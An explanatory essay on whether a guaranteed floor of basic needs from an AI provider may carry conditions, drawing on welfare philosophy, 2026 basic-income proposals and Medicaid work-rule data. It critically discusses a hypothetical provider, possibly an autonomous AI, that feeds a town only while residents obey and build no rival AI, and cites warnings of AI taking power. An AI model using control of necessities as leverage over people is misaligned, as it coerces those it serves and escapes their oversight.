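# Conditional provision by an AI provider: when a guaranteed floor of basic needs becomes leverage

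## What would a conditional floor from an AI provider be?

A conditional floor is a guaranteed minimum of basic needs (food, water, shelter and medicine, or the income to buy them) that people keep only while they behave as the provider requires. Governments have long attached conditions to such support, and philosophers and lawyers have long debated which conditions are acceptable. The question gets harder if AI comes to do most of the work in an economy, because people could then rely entirely on the floor when whoever runs the AI no longer needs anything from them. Few authors have written about that situation directly. Most of the useful arguments concern states and employers, and applying them to AI requires some care.

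Suppose a town of ten thousand people lives off an automated economy. Machines grow its food, clean its water and make its medicines, and driverless vans deliver the goods free every week. Hardly anyone has a paid job, because machines do the same work for less. One morning the supplier notifies every household that its deliveries will continue only while it obeys the supplier's instructions, does not rebel, and does not build an AI that could rival the supplier's own.

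Nobody has threatened violence, and the food is as good as it was last week. Many people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong, but it is hard to explain what.

### Who sent the notice?

The provider, meaning whoever controls delivery of the floor, could be an autonomous AI system, a company that owns AI, or a state that runs its economy with AI. Losing the floor would deprive residents of the same necessities in each case, but their remedies would differ considerably. If the provider is a state, they may be able to bring a constitutional challenge or vote in the next election. A company has owners and regulators, and residents might sue it or ask the government to overrule it. An AI system that pursues its own goals may have no owner able to control it, and a court order to resume deliveries would achieve little unless somebody had the physical means to enforce it.

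In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the danger of AI systems that take power for themselves from the danger of obedient AI systems that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" uses to take it. He also describes how a small group could become so rich that it controls government policy through influence alone.

Control can also be split between a state and a company it hires. From 2011 the British government contracted out employment support for benefit claimants to private companies and non-profits. *Welfare Sanctions and Conditionality in the UK* (Watts, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2014) reports a sharp rise in penalty decisions that officials later cancelled, apparently largely because of errors in the contractors' paperwork. If a state hired a company to run the AI that fed the town, a household that lost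 its deliveries by mistake would first have to find out whether the state or the company was responsible.

### Which conditions give leverage?

Very few welfare rights are completely unconditional, as the social policy professor Peter Dwyer points out in the Power to Persuade interview *Carrots, sticks, and individual support in the welfare system*. So it matters what sort of condition the provider sets. Clasen and Clegg (2007), in *Levels and Levers of Conditionality*, sorted welfare conditions into three levels, and Shutes (2016), in *Work-related conditionality and the access to social benefits*, explains how they fit together. Conditions of category fix which group a benefit is for, such as unemployed or disabled people. Conditions of circumstance assess the individual case, for example through a means test or a record of past contributions. Conditions of conduct set what people who already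 qualify must do to keep receiving support, such as looking for work.

In the town, a rule that only residents get deliveries would be a condition of category. A rule that households with their own farmland get less would be a condition of circumstance. Both are eligibility conditions, which concern who people are or what they need. The three terms in the notice are conduct conditions, and the sanction for breaking them is the loss of deliveries. Watts and colleagues note that the heaviest sanction under the British rules that took effect in October 2012 was the complete withdrawal of unemployment benefit for three years, for repeated serious breaches.

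The conduct conditions give the provider leverage, the ability to change what people do by controlling something they need. Leverage works only if residents can see that one choice keeps the vans coming and another stops them. Obedience can be a condition of this kind because residents can choose each week whether to obey. A rule that only people born in the town may eat would be cruel to newcomers, but it wouldn't change their behaviour because they can do nothing to satisfy it.

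Shutes points out that eligibility rules can also steer conduct indirectly. A migrant whose visa depends on one employer has to stay on good terms with that employer, although the rule is about immigration status. Other migrants may avoid claiming benefits they have a right to, because they need to show economic independence when they apply for permanent residence. The town's residence rule could work in the same way. If the nearest alternative food supply is two hundred miles away, a rule that only residents eat also gives people a reason never to leave. The provider could even define a "resident" as someone with a clean record of compliance. The label on a condition therefore matters less than whether people can meet or fail it by choice. An eligibility condition gives the provider leverage only so far as it works as a conduct condition.

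The town's terms also differ in purpose from ordinary welfare rules. Job-search requirements are meant to get claimants into work, and their defenders argue that people who can work owe something back. Nothing in the notice helps residents support themselves, and the ban on rival AI removes one way they might do so.

### Subsistence as a basic right

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue gave a reason to treat subsistence differently from a service like a gym, which can acceptably expel members who break its rules. For Shue, a right is a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats, meaning those that are common, serious and possible to remedy. Being safe by luck is not enough. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, gives the example of a man who is highly vulnerable to assault and does not enjoy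 his right against it, even though nobody has attacked him yet. By the same test, residents whose deliveries have never failed may still lack a right to them if the provider could stop them at any time. Philosophers of domination share this worry.

A right is basic, in Shue's sense, when people must enjoy it in order to enjoy any other right. His argument that subsistence is such a right runs as follows in Tomalty's reconstruction:

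1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and enjoying it requires the enjoyment of a second thing, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
2. People have at least some rights, for example the right against torture.
3. Enjoying any right requires the enjoyment of subsistence.
4. So everyone has a right to subsistence.

Shue spent most of his effort on the third step. He argued partly that people too weak from hunger to leave home cannot make much use of freedom of assembly. As the political theorist Simon Caney objected, this does not cover every right, since equality before the law does not require anyone to be strong. Shue's better reason is that people without food are open to coercion. He imagined someone offering a starving person food on the condition that they undergo a limited amount of non-fatal torture. A well-fed person would refuse, but a starving person might accept,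 and so does not securely enjoy the right against torture even if nobody has made the offer yet.

Shue's torture contract makes provision conditional on giving up one right. The obedience term extends that condition to every right, because the next instruction could concern any of them. The residents may have a legal right to free speech, but an instruction to stop criticising the supplier would end that freedom in practice. The following week's instruction could concern worship or meetings in the town hall.

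Critics of Shue reply that a state could outlaw torture contracts, and hungry people would then enjoy their right against torture while remaining hungry. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford answers that a person accepts such a contract only because starving is worse, so a ban alone leaves that person worse off. Tomalty finds this argument more plausible than Shue's original version. Ashford gives the real example of child labour, where a ban protects children's right not to work but also takes away the means to eat in many families. Protecting the right without harming the person who holds it therefore requires guaranteeing subsistence, which removes the reason for accepting the bargain. In the town, the critics face another difficulty, because a ban needs an enforcer. A government could forbid a company to impose the three terms, but if the provider is the government itself, or an AI system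 that nobody controls, the residents would have to ask the provider to outlaw its own terms.

Tomalty still rejects Shue's conclusion that all humans have a moral right to subsistence. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Tomalty argues that a right must be a claim against somebody in particular, and that it is unclear who owes help to most of the world's poor. On this view, Shue's argument supports only a legal right to subsistence, which people hold mainly against their own state. Tomalty's objection concerns world poverty and looks weaker in the town, where one provider controls every delivery and everyone knows who stopped the vans. It is less clear that the provider owed the residents deliveries in the first place. That could depend on whether it had displaced the farms and jobs that used to feed them.

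### Labour as leverage

Employers and rulers have always been able to threaten people's livelihoods, but those people could usually threaten something in return. Workers can quit or strike, which reduces the employer's output. Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, argues that work gives people leverage in society, and that even the worst rulers depended on their subjects' labour. Amodei thinks that democracy rests on the population being necessary to the economy, and that the social contract may stop working if it no longer is.

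Suppose feeding a resident costs the provider 10 a week, and the resident's work is worth 30 a week to the provider. If the provider cuts the resident off and the work stops, it saves 10 but loses 30, so residents who refuse an instruction together have a decent chance of getting it changed. If machines take over the work, the resident's labour is worth nothing to the provider, and cutting the resident off saves 10 and loses nothing. The resident still needs food just as much. Formal models of bargaining between humans and AI include much more, such as what each side could do by force. Lermen adds that if the police and the army are automated as well, rebellion and protest stop being realistic options.

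Many states feed young children and people with severe illnesses, who cannot strike, so Lermen goes too far in concluding that being useful is what keeps people alive. Votes, family ties and law protect people who have no labour to withhold. But these people live in societies where most adults still work, and nobody knows how well the same safeguards would protect people in a society where almost no one does.

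It is also uncertain whether human labour will lose its value. Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor in April 2026 that mass unemployment remained speculative. US unemployment was then 4.3%, and Bourne argued that people would move to other jobs because comparative advantage does not disappear when machines improve, meaning that people can still gain by trading what they do least badly, even with a partner who is better at everything. Amodei replies that this logic starts to break down once AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worth the trouble. The disagreement can't be settled with current employment figures, because it is about much stronger AI than those figures reflect. Even a partial loss of value would matter, because the provider in the invented example starts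 to gain from cutting people off as soon as their work is worth less than 10.

*AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else must do so to sustain demand. Companies that compete for those consumers would have some reason to keep them happy. A single provider would not, because it would only be getting back money it had just handed out, so a monthly payment would give residents no leverage over it as customers. Liu's *Beyond Redistribution* makes a related criticism of basic income as technology executives present it, which is that it redistributes income but leaves ownership of technology, production and data concentrated.

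### What leaders proposed in 2026

Company leaders and politicians made several proposals in 2026 for supporting people whose work AI replaces. They mostly said little or nothing about conditions on that support.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Amodei wrote that long-term income support for much of the labour force would probably become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He suggested "mechanisms such as universal basic income", funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Mureithi defines basic income as unconditional and paid to everyone regardless of job or wealth, so proposing it in that sense rules out conduct conditions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income and sovereign wealth models for unprecedented unemployment, and prioritises expanded unemployment insurance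 for less severe disruption. Unemployment insurance is the more modest idea and the more likely to come with conduct conditions. British unemployment benefit, for example, has always required claimants to be available for work.

*"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" through regular federal cheques and repeated the phrase at the White House in September. The word "universal" suggests that nobody would have to qualify, and Semafor's account mentions no conditions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. According to Knight, he now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing power for each person. A share of compute raises the problem of conditions in a new form, because people would have to use it on somebody's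 machines, and whoever runs them normally sets the terms of use.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told Semafor about his proposal for an "AI Dividend". Government stakes in leading AI companies and a tax on AI usage would fund direct payments. The payments would start automatically when the economy met certain conditions, and Bores mentioned no conditions on recipients' behaviour.

The most detailed plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders. His bill would put half the ownership of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million into a public fund run by seven commissioners, Fortune (2026) reported in June. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to "everyone in America". According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the payments would go to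 "the American people", which might or might not include foreign residents. That is a question of eligibility, and a payment that really went to everyone could not depend on conduct. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). The Sanders bill was still a proposal in August, when a congressional report warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

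A dividend of $1,000 a year is far too little to live on. Bourne estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, roughly ten times what the Sanders dividend would pay out. Losing the dividend would hurt but not starve anyone, so a threat to withhold it would have limited force. Sanders's office hopes the fund will eventually secure a decent standard of living for everyone, including health care. If it did, any conduct condition a later government attached would be far more powerful.

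Governments have added conditions to benefits after introducing them. British lone parents on one of the main benefits faced light or no work requirements until interviews became compulsory in 2001. From 2008 ministers moved them in stages onto the much stricter unemployment benefit, starting with those whose children were older, and by 2012 the move covered parents whose youngest child was five or over. Much of this required no new rule about conduct, because the government only had to change which parents counted as jobseekers.

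## Does a duty to give something back justify conditions?

British governments defended stricter benefit rules by appealing to "rights and responsibilities". White and Cooke complain in *Taking responsibility* (2007) that politicians have used that phrase to justify quite different ideas. One is that anyone who lives on other people's work owes them something in return. Another is that obligations are good for the people who have them, and a third is that voters will pay for a floor only if it comes with conditions. All three arguments developed in economies where most adults work.

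### Doing one's bit

Stuart White, a political theorist at Oxford, has worked out the idea of owing something back in most detail. In *The Civic Minimum* (2003), White defends "fair reciprocity", the principle that citizens who share in what their society produces should make a productive contribution in return, so long as its institutions are sufficiently just in other respects. The case for conduct conditions then runs roughly as follows:

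1. The goods that support people on benefits come from other citizens' work.
2. People who willingly take a share of those goods, and who are able to contribute, owe a reasonable contribution in return.
3. They owe it only if their society offers them fair enough opportunities and rewards.
4. Their society does offer these.
5. The state may enforce this duty, if doing so does not damage other aims of justice too much.
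6. So the state may make support conditional on contributing.

Karl Widerquist, who reviewed the book for the Citizen's Income Trust, quotes White's reason for the second step. Anyone who claims a right to a decent income must grant everyone else the same right. If guaranteeing that income "requires that work be done", each person who claims it has at least a provisional duty to share in the work. Because ability is partly luck, White and Cooke ask only for a reasonable effort given a person's abilities, not a contribution that matches what the person receives.

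The political left has often shared this view. In a 2012 post on a University of Oxford politics blog, White cites the Spanish anarchist Isaac Puente, who proposed in 1932 that town workers carry a pass-book recording their hours, which would entitle them to goods. In the countryside, people who were fit to work but refused would lose their right to consume and to take part in the local council.

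White differs from Puente mainly over the third step. Slaves had no duty to contribute to the society that enslaved them, so a duty to work must depend on how society treats the worker. White and Cooke turn this into four tests. People must have a fair chance at education and jobs, and fair pay when they work. Everyone who can contribute must do so, including heirs who could live off a fortune. The rules must also recognise different kinds of contribution, such as unpaid care. White and Cooke judged that Britain in 2007 did not fully pass any of these tests. They concluded that a less just society can expect less of its disadvantaged citizens, though not necessarily nothing, and should be more careful about enforcing what it does expect.

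Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson attach a similar condition in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1998). They argue that welfare obligations are mutual: people who need income support have a duty to work, but only if their fellow citizens provide adequate jobs and help with child care. The American political scientist Lawrence Mead instead thinks concerns about justice should wait until recipients are working, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of *Welfare Reform and Political Theory*, a collection he co-edited.

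Daskal (2008), in *Fellow Citizenship and U.S. Welfare Policy*, tries to preserve both society's duty to share and the recipient's duty to contribute by imagining what each side could reasonably say to the other. In his clearest case, a free-rider deliberately benefits from other people's efforts, could easily contribute or compensate them, and refuses. The others can reasonably decline to share with him. But they cannot reasonably tell a person who wants to take part that they will neither share with her nor let her contribute. Daskal therefore defends a duty to work for most recipients, along with public jobs of last resort and an end to time limits on American welfare.

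### One-sided bargains and uncounted work

Governments have usually enforced recipients' obligations more strictly than their own. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Structures of Mutual Obligation*, accepts that people have strong intuitions about fair play but denies that these imply that people must work for their benefits, because citizens can arrange reciprocity in many other ways. Moss, in *Ethics, politics & mutual obligation*, notes that many unemployed people have paid tax before and will again. Nobody asks hospital patients to work off their treatment once they recover. An official Australian report said the obligations of government and business were no less important than those of individuals, yet it set no enforceable duties for business. Meanwhile, welfare groups expected more than 220,000 people to incur penalties in 1999–2000.

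Daskal and White could reply that this is a reason to enforce the other half too, and to ask less of recipients until someone does. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument much harder to apply. Widerquist counts eighteen policies in White's plan for a society fair enough to demand work, including very high inheritance taxes and public oversight of how people spend their capital grants. White seems to accept that some rich people would still live comfortably without working. Widerquist asks why solidarity should permit that but require every able-bodied person on the minimum to work.

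Any rule that penalises free-riders will also penalise some people who aren't free-riding. In *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare* (2009), Goodin observes that if an office merely requires claimants to attend an interview, 5 to 10% will miss it, often because a message went astray or a child was ill. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are shirking, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly failing 5% of everyone else. It catches 180 shirkers and punishes 490 people who did nothing wrong. If half the claimants were shirking, the same test would catch 4,500 and wrongly punish 250. Checks are therefore hardest to justify when most claimants deserve help, as they do in a recession, although Goodin thinks that is when politicians have every incentive to tighten them. Good appeals, which White and Cooke ask for, would reduce the damage, but they can't undo a week without food.

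Rules that count only paid jobs also overlook unpaid care, treating a mother at home with three children as though she were doing nothing. According to White and Cooke, Mead replies that care lacks the clear accountability for performance that employment has, so the public cannot tell whether it is getting a real contribution. Daskal agrees that parents at home contribute, but argues that most single parents could raise their children and hold a job, and so impose a smaller burden on everyone else. He is more cautious about parents of babies and toddlers.

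Daskal's reply works only if a suitable job exists and pays the parent enough to offset the cost of childcare. What counts as a contribution also changes over time. White points out in *Three Questions* that in 1911 the liberal writer Leonard Hobhouse could comfortably describe paying mothers to raise their children as payment for a service. By the early 1990s, many Americans saw single mothers as parasites for doing the same thing. Whoever decides what counts as a contribution has a good deal of power over the people who must make one.

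### Should surfers be fed?

The philosopher John Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and would have no claim on public funds. Philippe Van Parijs, a philosopher who defends basic income, took the surfers' side. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he points out that nobody alive made the land or the natural resources, and that people inherit most technology and much wealth. He thinks everyone has an equal claim to these assets, so someone who uses more than an equal share should compensate those who use less.

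Suppose two people share an island with two fields, and one wants to farm both while the other wants to surf. If the farmer pays rent for the second field, the surfer gets an income without working. She gets it in exchange for her half of something neither of them made, so she is not living off the farmer's labour. Van Parijs extends the argument to jobs. When there are too few good jobs, the people who hold them earn more than they would if everyone could compete for the work, and he treats the extra as rent on a scarce asset. Taxing that rent can pay for a much larger basic income than taxing land alone.

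White answers with another island example. Two shipwrecked people spend a day failing to catch fish with their hands, then wash ashore and find good fishing gear left by earlier inhabitants. One fishes all day while the other refuses, and in the evening the one who refused asks for half the catch, arguing that the gear belongs to them both. White finds this claim obviously weak because, although the gear made the catch possible, someone still had to fish.

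According to Widerquist's *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White concedes that an unconditional income largely escapes the charge of exploiting workers if it is paid for by taxes on natural resources and past wealth. But he objects that those assets could not fund an adequate income, and that jobs are different because they yield nothing unless somebody works. His disagreement with Van Parijs is therefore partly about how much of a modern economy's output comes without anybody's effort.

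In *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, Lister (2020) finds a further gap in White's position. If a duty to contribute comes with the benefit, the surfer could decline the benefit and owe nothing. Lister argues that to sustain the objection, its defenders must treat reciprocity as a limit on the duty to help, so that no one has a duty to share with someone who could reciprocate and won't. That version is harsher than it looks, because it allows people who refuse to contribute to go without support even when others could easily afford to help them.

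### Obligations for the recipient's own good

Mead's best-known argument does not depend on what recipients owe anyone. He describes the long-term poor as "dutiful but defeated", in a phrase that Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick (2023) quote in *Advancing Value Pluralist Approaches to Social Policy Controversies*. The argument goes like this:

1. Most people on welfare share the ordinary belief that they should work.
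2. Many of them fail to act on it because they are discouraged or can't summon the will, and not because they have different values.
3. A mixture of help and enforced obligation would get more of them to live as they themselves want.
4. That is a good reason to impose the obligation.

On these premises, imposing Mead's rules is like dragging a friend to the gym at their own request. But in *Behavioural Conditionality*, the economist Guy Standing says Mead wants benefits to be mean, and work requirements to be onerous enough that people leave welfare altogether. Someone who gives up a benefit because the rules are unbearable has not necessarily started living as they wish.

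Standing proposes a Paternalism Test, under which a policy is unjust if it controls some groups in ways that it does not control the most free. He argues that if school attendance matters, the law should require it of every family, with the same penalty for a banker as for a cleaner. He also thinks a right must be unconditional to be a right, though a person can forfeit it by a voluntary act and after due process. He predicts that conditions will multiply, because officials who find that one has failed will add another to make people comply with the first.

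Katherine Curchin, an Australian social policy scholar, worries more about the combined effect of conditions than about any single one. In *How much behavioural conditionality is too much?*, she discusses Australia's "No Jab, No Pay" policy, which uses family payments and childcare subsidies to encourage parents to vaccinate their children. She argues that threats to income can displace motives people already have, such as wanting to be a good mother. Governments also hold more and more linked records about behaviour, so they can tie payments to conduct that has little to do with the payments' purpose. Each condition might take away only a little autonomy, but enough of them together amount to surveillance of poor people.

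Supporters of the vaccination policy answer that parents who refuse benefit from other families' immunity without taking the small risk that produces it. This is another reciprocity argument, and a decent one, because the contribution is specific and protects other people. But it doesn't explain why only families who need the money should face the pressure. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick reply more generally that no humane welfare system could avoid paternalism entirely, since young children and some adults with very limited capacity need others to decide for them. So the dispute is over how far paternalism should reach. Mead's case also depends on whether obligations help the people subject to them, and studies of sanctions give mixed results.

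### Will people pay for unconditional support?

The argument from public consent is that a floor lasts only as long as the people who pay for it are willing to keep paying, and they are more willing when recipients who can contribute have to do so. Conditions therefore protect the floor, and recipients are better off with a conditional floor than with none.

Some evidence supports the second of these claims. White and Cooke cite a study in which 78 per cent of people thought it right to make unemployment benefit depend on taking active steps towards work. White argues in *Three Questions* that voters are most likely to support a decent minimum if they see it as one side of a contract. Standing calls the whole argument morally dubious. Governments that present a benefit as help for the deserving encourage taxpayers to look for the undeserving, and the result may be smaller benefits and tighter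 rules. Both predictions are plausible, and which comes true could vary by country. Even if White is right, popularity shows only that a condition is politically useful, since the same majority might support an unfair one.

### Different values or different facts?

Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick examine conditional welfare from six perspectives that a person of goodwill could hold. They defend value pluralism, the view that several moral values are real and important and that none reduces to the others, and they reject the idea that one side of the debate cares about poor people and the other about money.

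Rights theorists usually refuse to trade a person's subsistence for any social benefit. Utilitarians add up the effects on everyone, which in practice gives extra weight to the people who have least, because a little money makes more difference to them. Contractualists such as White ask whether the bargain is fair, while communitarians think people owe things to their community even if the bargain is unfair. Paternalists care about the recipient's own good. Social justice theorists may reward effort, but only after everyone's basic needs are met.

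These starting points can lead to the same policy. The social policy scholar Alan Deacon found that three different moral frameworks could justify British rules against anti-social behaviour by social tenants, although many academics thought the rules oppressive. Watts-Cobbe and Fitzpatrick expect similar agreement on some mild conditions that are shown to help people, such as certain schemes in poorer countries that pay families to send their children to school. They find the harshest American and British sanctions hard to defend from almost any of the six perspectives. Their main practical advice is to test the factual claims in each argument, since a sincere paternalist should change her mind if a policy harms the people it is meant to help.

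That method is also useful for the automated town, where an argument can rest on a good value and still fail because the facts it relied on have changed.

### When machines do the work

White, Mead and their critics wrote about states, and none of their works discusses an AI provider, so applying them to the town is a new step. The argument from reciprocity is weaker there, because White derived a duty to share in the work from the fact that an income guarantee requires work, and machines do nearly all of the town's work. The residents also don't fit Daskal's description of free-riders, because they have hardly anything useful to withhold. They are closer to the people in his other conversation, who want to take part and are told they can't. The ban on rival AI even forbids one of the few contributions some residents could make.

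A little work would probably remain. Suppose the machines need fifty full-time human technicians, or about 2,000 hours of work a week. Shared among 6,000 able adults, that is twenty minutes each, and most of them would be bad at it. The technicians could fairly expect something extra for their work. But a duty to work twenty minutes a week cannot justify demanding obedience for the whole week.

A complaint about free-riding also depends on somebody bearing a cost. In the earlier example, feeding a resident cost the provider 10 a week. If automation cuts that to 0.1, the provider can feed all ten thousand residents for what it used to spend on a hundred. Some cost remains, because land, energy and computing power have other uses. While that cost is large, the argument from reciprocity keeps some force, and it might still be reasonable to expect most people to work in a half-automated economy.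 As the cost falls, there is less that anyone could ask residents to repay.

Suppose earlier inhabitants of White's island had left boats that fish by themselves. One castaway reaches the controls first and tells the other that she may eat if she does as she is told. He has not fished either, so he cannot complain that she wants to live off his effort. White's concession about natural resources and past wealth would then apply to most of the catch. White doubted whether such assets could fund an adequate income, but in a fully automated economy they might.

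A company would object that it built the AI systems, and that its engineers' work and its investors' risks entitle them to a return. White could accept that claim, since his plan would limit returns on capital to what reflects a genuine sacrifice. Yet modern AI systems also learned from text and code that millions of people wrote, and they rest on generations of science. Nobody can say what percentage of the output comes from each source, because the systems would not exist without both, so the company and the public each have a claim to part of it. A fair return for the company would in any case be money, not authority over what residents say or whom they meet.

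Residents might owe some consideration to an AI provider acting for itself, if it has interests of its own and gives up something it cares about to make the deliveries. Whether any AI system has such interests is disputed. White's proviso would apply even to a system that had them, and a provider that allows no alternative source of food has not offered fair terms.

### Could obedience or restraint be a contribution?

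General obedience is a poor form of reciprocity, though the provider might count it as giving something back, because residents cannot know in advance whether following the next instruction will help anyone. If the provider instructs a resident to sit with a sick neighbour, her visit is a real contribution, but it would be one without the instruction too. The neighbour benefits from the care, while the obedience adds only to the provider's power. If the provider instructs her to stop criticising it, her compliance contributes nothing to anyone's food or shelter.

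Restraint is a better candidate, because people do benefit from not being attacked. White and Cooke mention the philosopher Tommie Shelby's distinction between duties that come from taking part in fair cooperation and more basic duties, such as not attacking others. Basic duties depend much less on whether society is fair, which also makes them a poor return for food. Residents should refrain from murder whether or not the vans arrive, and a court can punish murderers without starving them. The case for refraining from building rival AI is less clear. If a rival system would endanger the town, restraint would resemble vaccination, and the security reasons for such a rule need separate treatment. If the system would merely give residents another supplier, their restraint would protect a monopoly.

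### What survives in the town?

The paternalist argument for conditions can still apply under automation, because it never relied on recipients' work being valuable. An AI provider might know residents well enough to predict accurately which habits they would later regret, and it could let a resident ask to have their alcohol deliveries withheld. Mead's argument supports such an arrangement because the obligation serves a goal the resident already has, but it doesn't support a rule against rebellion, which serves the provider. Mead's conditions can also end, since a claimant who finds a job no longer has to satisfy the benefit office, whereas residents with no jobs to find could remain under supervision for the rest of their lives.

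What public consent means depends on who controls the machines. If a company does, the only payers whose consent matters are its owners, and saying that they won't feed people unless they obey only restates the threat. If the residents own the machines jointly through a democratic state, they are both the payers and the recipients. They could vote for conditions that bind all of them, which comes close to White's suggestion that people affected by conditions should help write them. But a vote would not make every condition fair to the minority who voted against it.

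Reciprocity is the argument for conditions that holds up best, but it gives the provider little support. People would still need company, care in old age and childcare, and many might prefer to get these from a person. Someone would also have to monitor the machines. Residents who are able to share in this work could owe it to one another, but that does not oblige them to obey the provider. Care, which benefit offices have often not counted as a contribution, might become the main one.

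It is also doubtful that residents should enforce the duty by withholding food. In *Three Questions*, White himself asks whether bare subsistence should depend on contribution at all and, if a parent refuses to contribute, how anyone could deny it to the parent without hurting the children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* describes a social minimum in terms of "reasonable access" to the resources for a minimally decent life. In an economy with plenty of jobs, a chance to earn those resources might count. The town's residents have no such chance, so for most of them the deliveries are the only access. If a healthy neighbour keeps skipping his turn at the care home, the residents could take away his place on the holiday list but continue to feed him.

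## What happens when basic support is made conditional?

In 2026 Nebraska began taking health insurance away from adults who could not show that they worked. It was the first American state to enforce a requirement that Congress had added the year before to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. White, Mead and their critics all made assumptions about how such rules affect people, and researchers have now tested some of them.

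### Nebraska's first four months

NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the state's Medicaid work rule applies to about 70,000 adults. They must work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time. Earning $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. The main exemptions are for people over 64, people who care for a child under 14, and people too medically frail to work, according to MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026).

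The state applied the rule to new applicants from 1 May and to existing enrollees from 1 July. More than nine in ten enrollees due for renewal in July and August kept their coverage, and 533 lost it. Of those, 43 lost it because they did not meet the requirement, and the other 490 because they had not sent in the information needed to show that they met it or were exempt.

Many new applicants also went without coverage. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or failed to get it. *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, a page by the local advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, lists 557 refused applications, which accounts for the difference between that total and the number who lost existing coverage. Missing information was the reason for 84% of the refusals. Another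 4,434 applicants failed to enrol, and the state gave the reason only as "any other reason", so the real total could be much higher.

Jeff Powell, a spokesman for the state's health department, told NPR that the rollout had been "very successful". He pointed out that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage and that 86% of affected applicants met the rule or qualified for an exclusion. His percentages are compatible with the critics' numbers, and together they imply that the state checked between 7,000 and 8,000 enrollees and established that 43 of them, well under 1%, were not doing what the law required.

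A missing form doesn't prove that somebody was working. Some of the 490 may have been idle, and others may have moved away or found different insurance. People also lost coverage over paperwork before the rule existed. *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 53% of removals from Medicaid there in September 2025 were procedural. Still, most people who faced the new check had little reason to avoid it. Among enrollees who kept their coverage, 61% were exempt, mainly because they were parents or frail. The state renewed another 2,449 people because of their activities, 97% of them on the basis of income, which officials can often look up without requiring a form.

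Supporters of the rule could answer that it had already pushed people into jobs, so few failed it. Nebraska's figures can't show whether this is true, because they include no comparison group.

They also don't show how a wrong decision affects the person concerned. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old man in Omaha, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He told NPR that a hospital then said he no longer had Medicaid, and that a call-centre worker said he hadn't met his work requirement. McCreary, who said he could hardly breathe, cancelled a scan and lost his chance to see a visiting doctor for another month. The exemption for frail people seems meant for someone in his condition, but he still had to get somebody to apply it.

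The losses could grow. Connecticut Public's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (2026) cites an estimate that 30,000 Nebraskans will lose coverage by 2028, with national estimates between 3 million and 8.6 million. A full round of renewals that removed 7% of 70,000 people would remove about 4,900, so the Nebraska estimate looks high unless later rounds remove a larger share or the rule keeps many applicants out. Other states may well do worse. The Georgetown center warned in May, in *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), that Nebraska's policy of accepting people's own declarations would reduce early harm there, and that federal officials did not intend other states to be so lenient.

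On 13 November the federal government gave the other states until July 2027 to start removing or refusing people who fail the requirement. The requirement still takes effect nationally on 1 January 2027, and states must still work out who meets it. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, explains that the government presented the delay as a chance to test and improve eligibility systems. States have until 11 December to decide whether to start removals in January anyway (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, but President Trump could veto a repeal.

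The delay should help with untrained staff and faulty software, but it will do less for a person who never opens the letter. An enrollee whom the state cannot verify has 30 days to send proof, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. That is a short time for someone who is ill or has just moved.

### Did work rules get people into work?

Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018. Over 18,000 people, nearly a quarter of those subject to the rule, lost coverage in the nine months before a federal judge stopped it, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Most of them had failed to file the right paperwork in time.

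*Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), by Benjamin Sommers and colleagues, provides the comparison that is missing for Nebraska. The researchers surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three other southern states, in 2016 and again in late 2018. Arkansas first applied its work requirement to people aged 30 to 49, so the researchers could compare that group with other age groups in Arkansas and with people of the same age in the other states. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not measurably increase. More than 95% of the people subject to the requirement already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about it.

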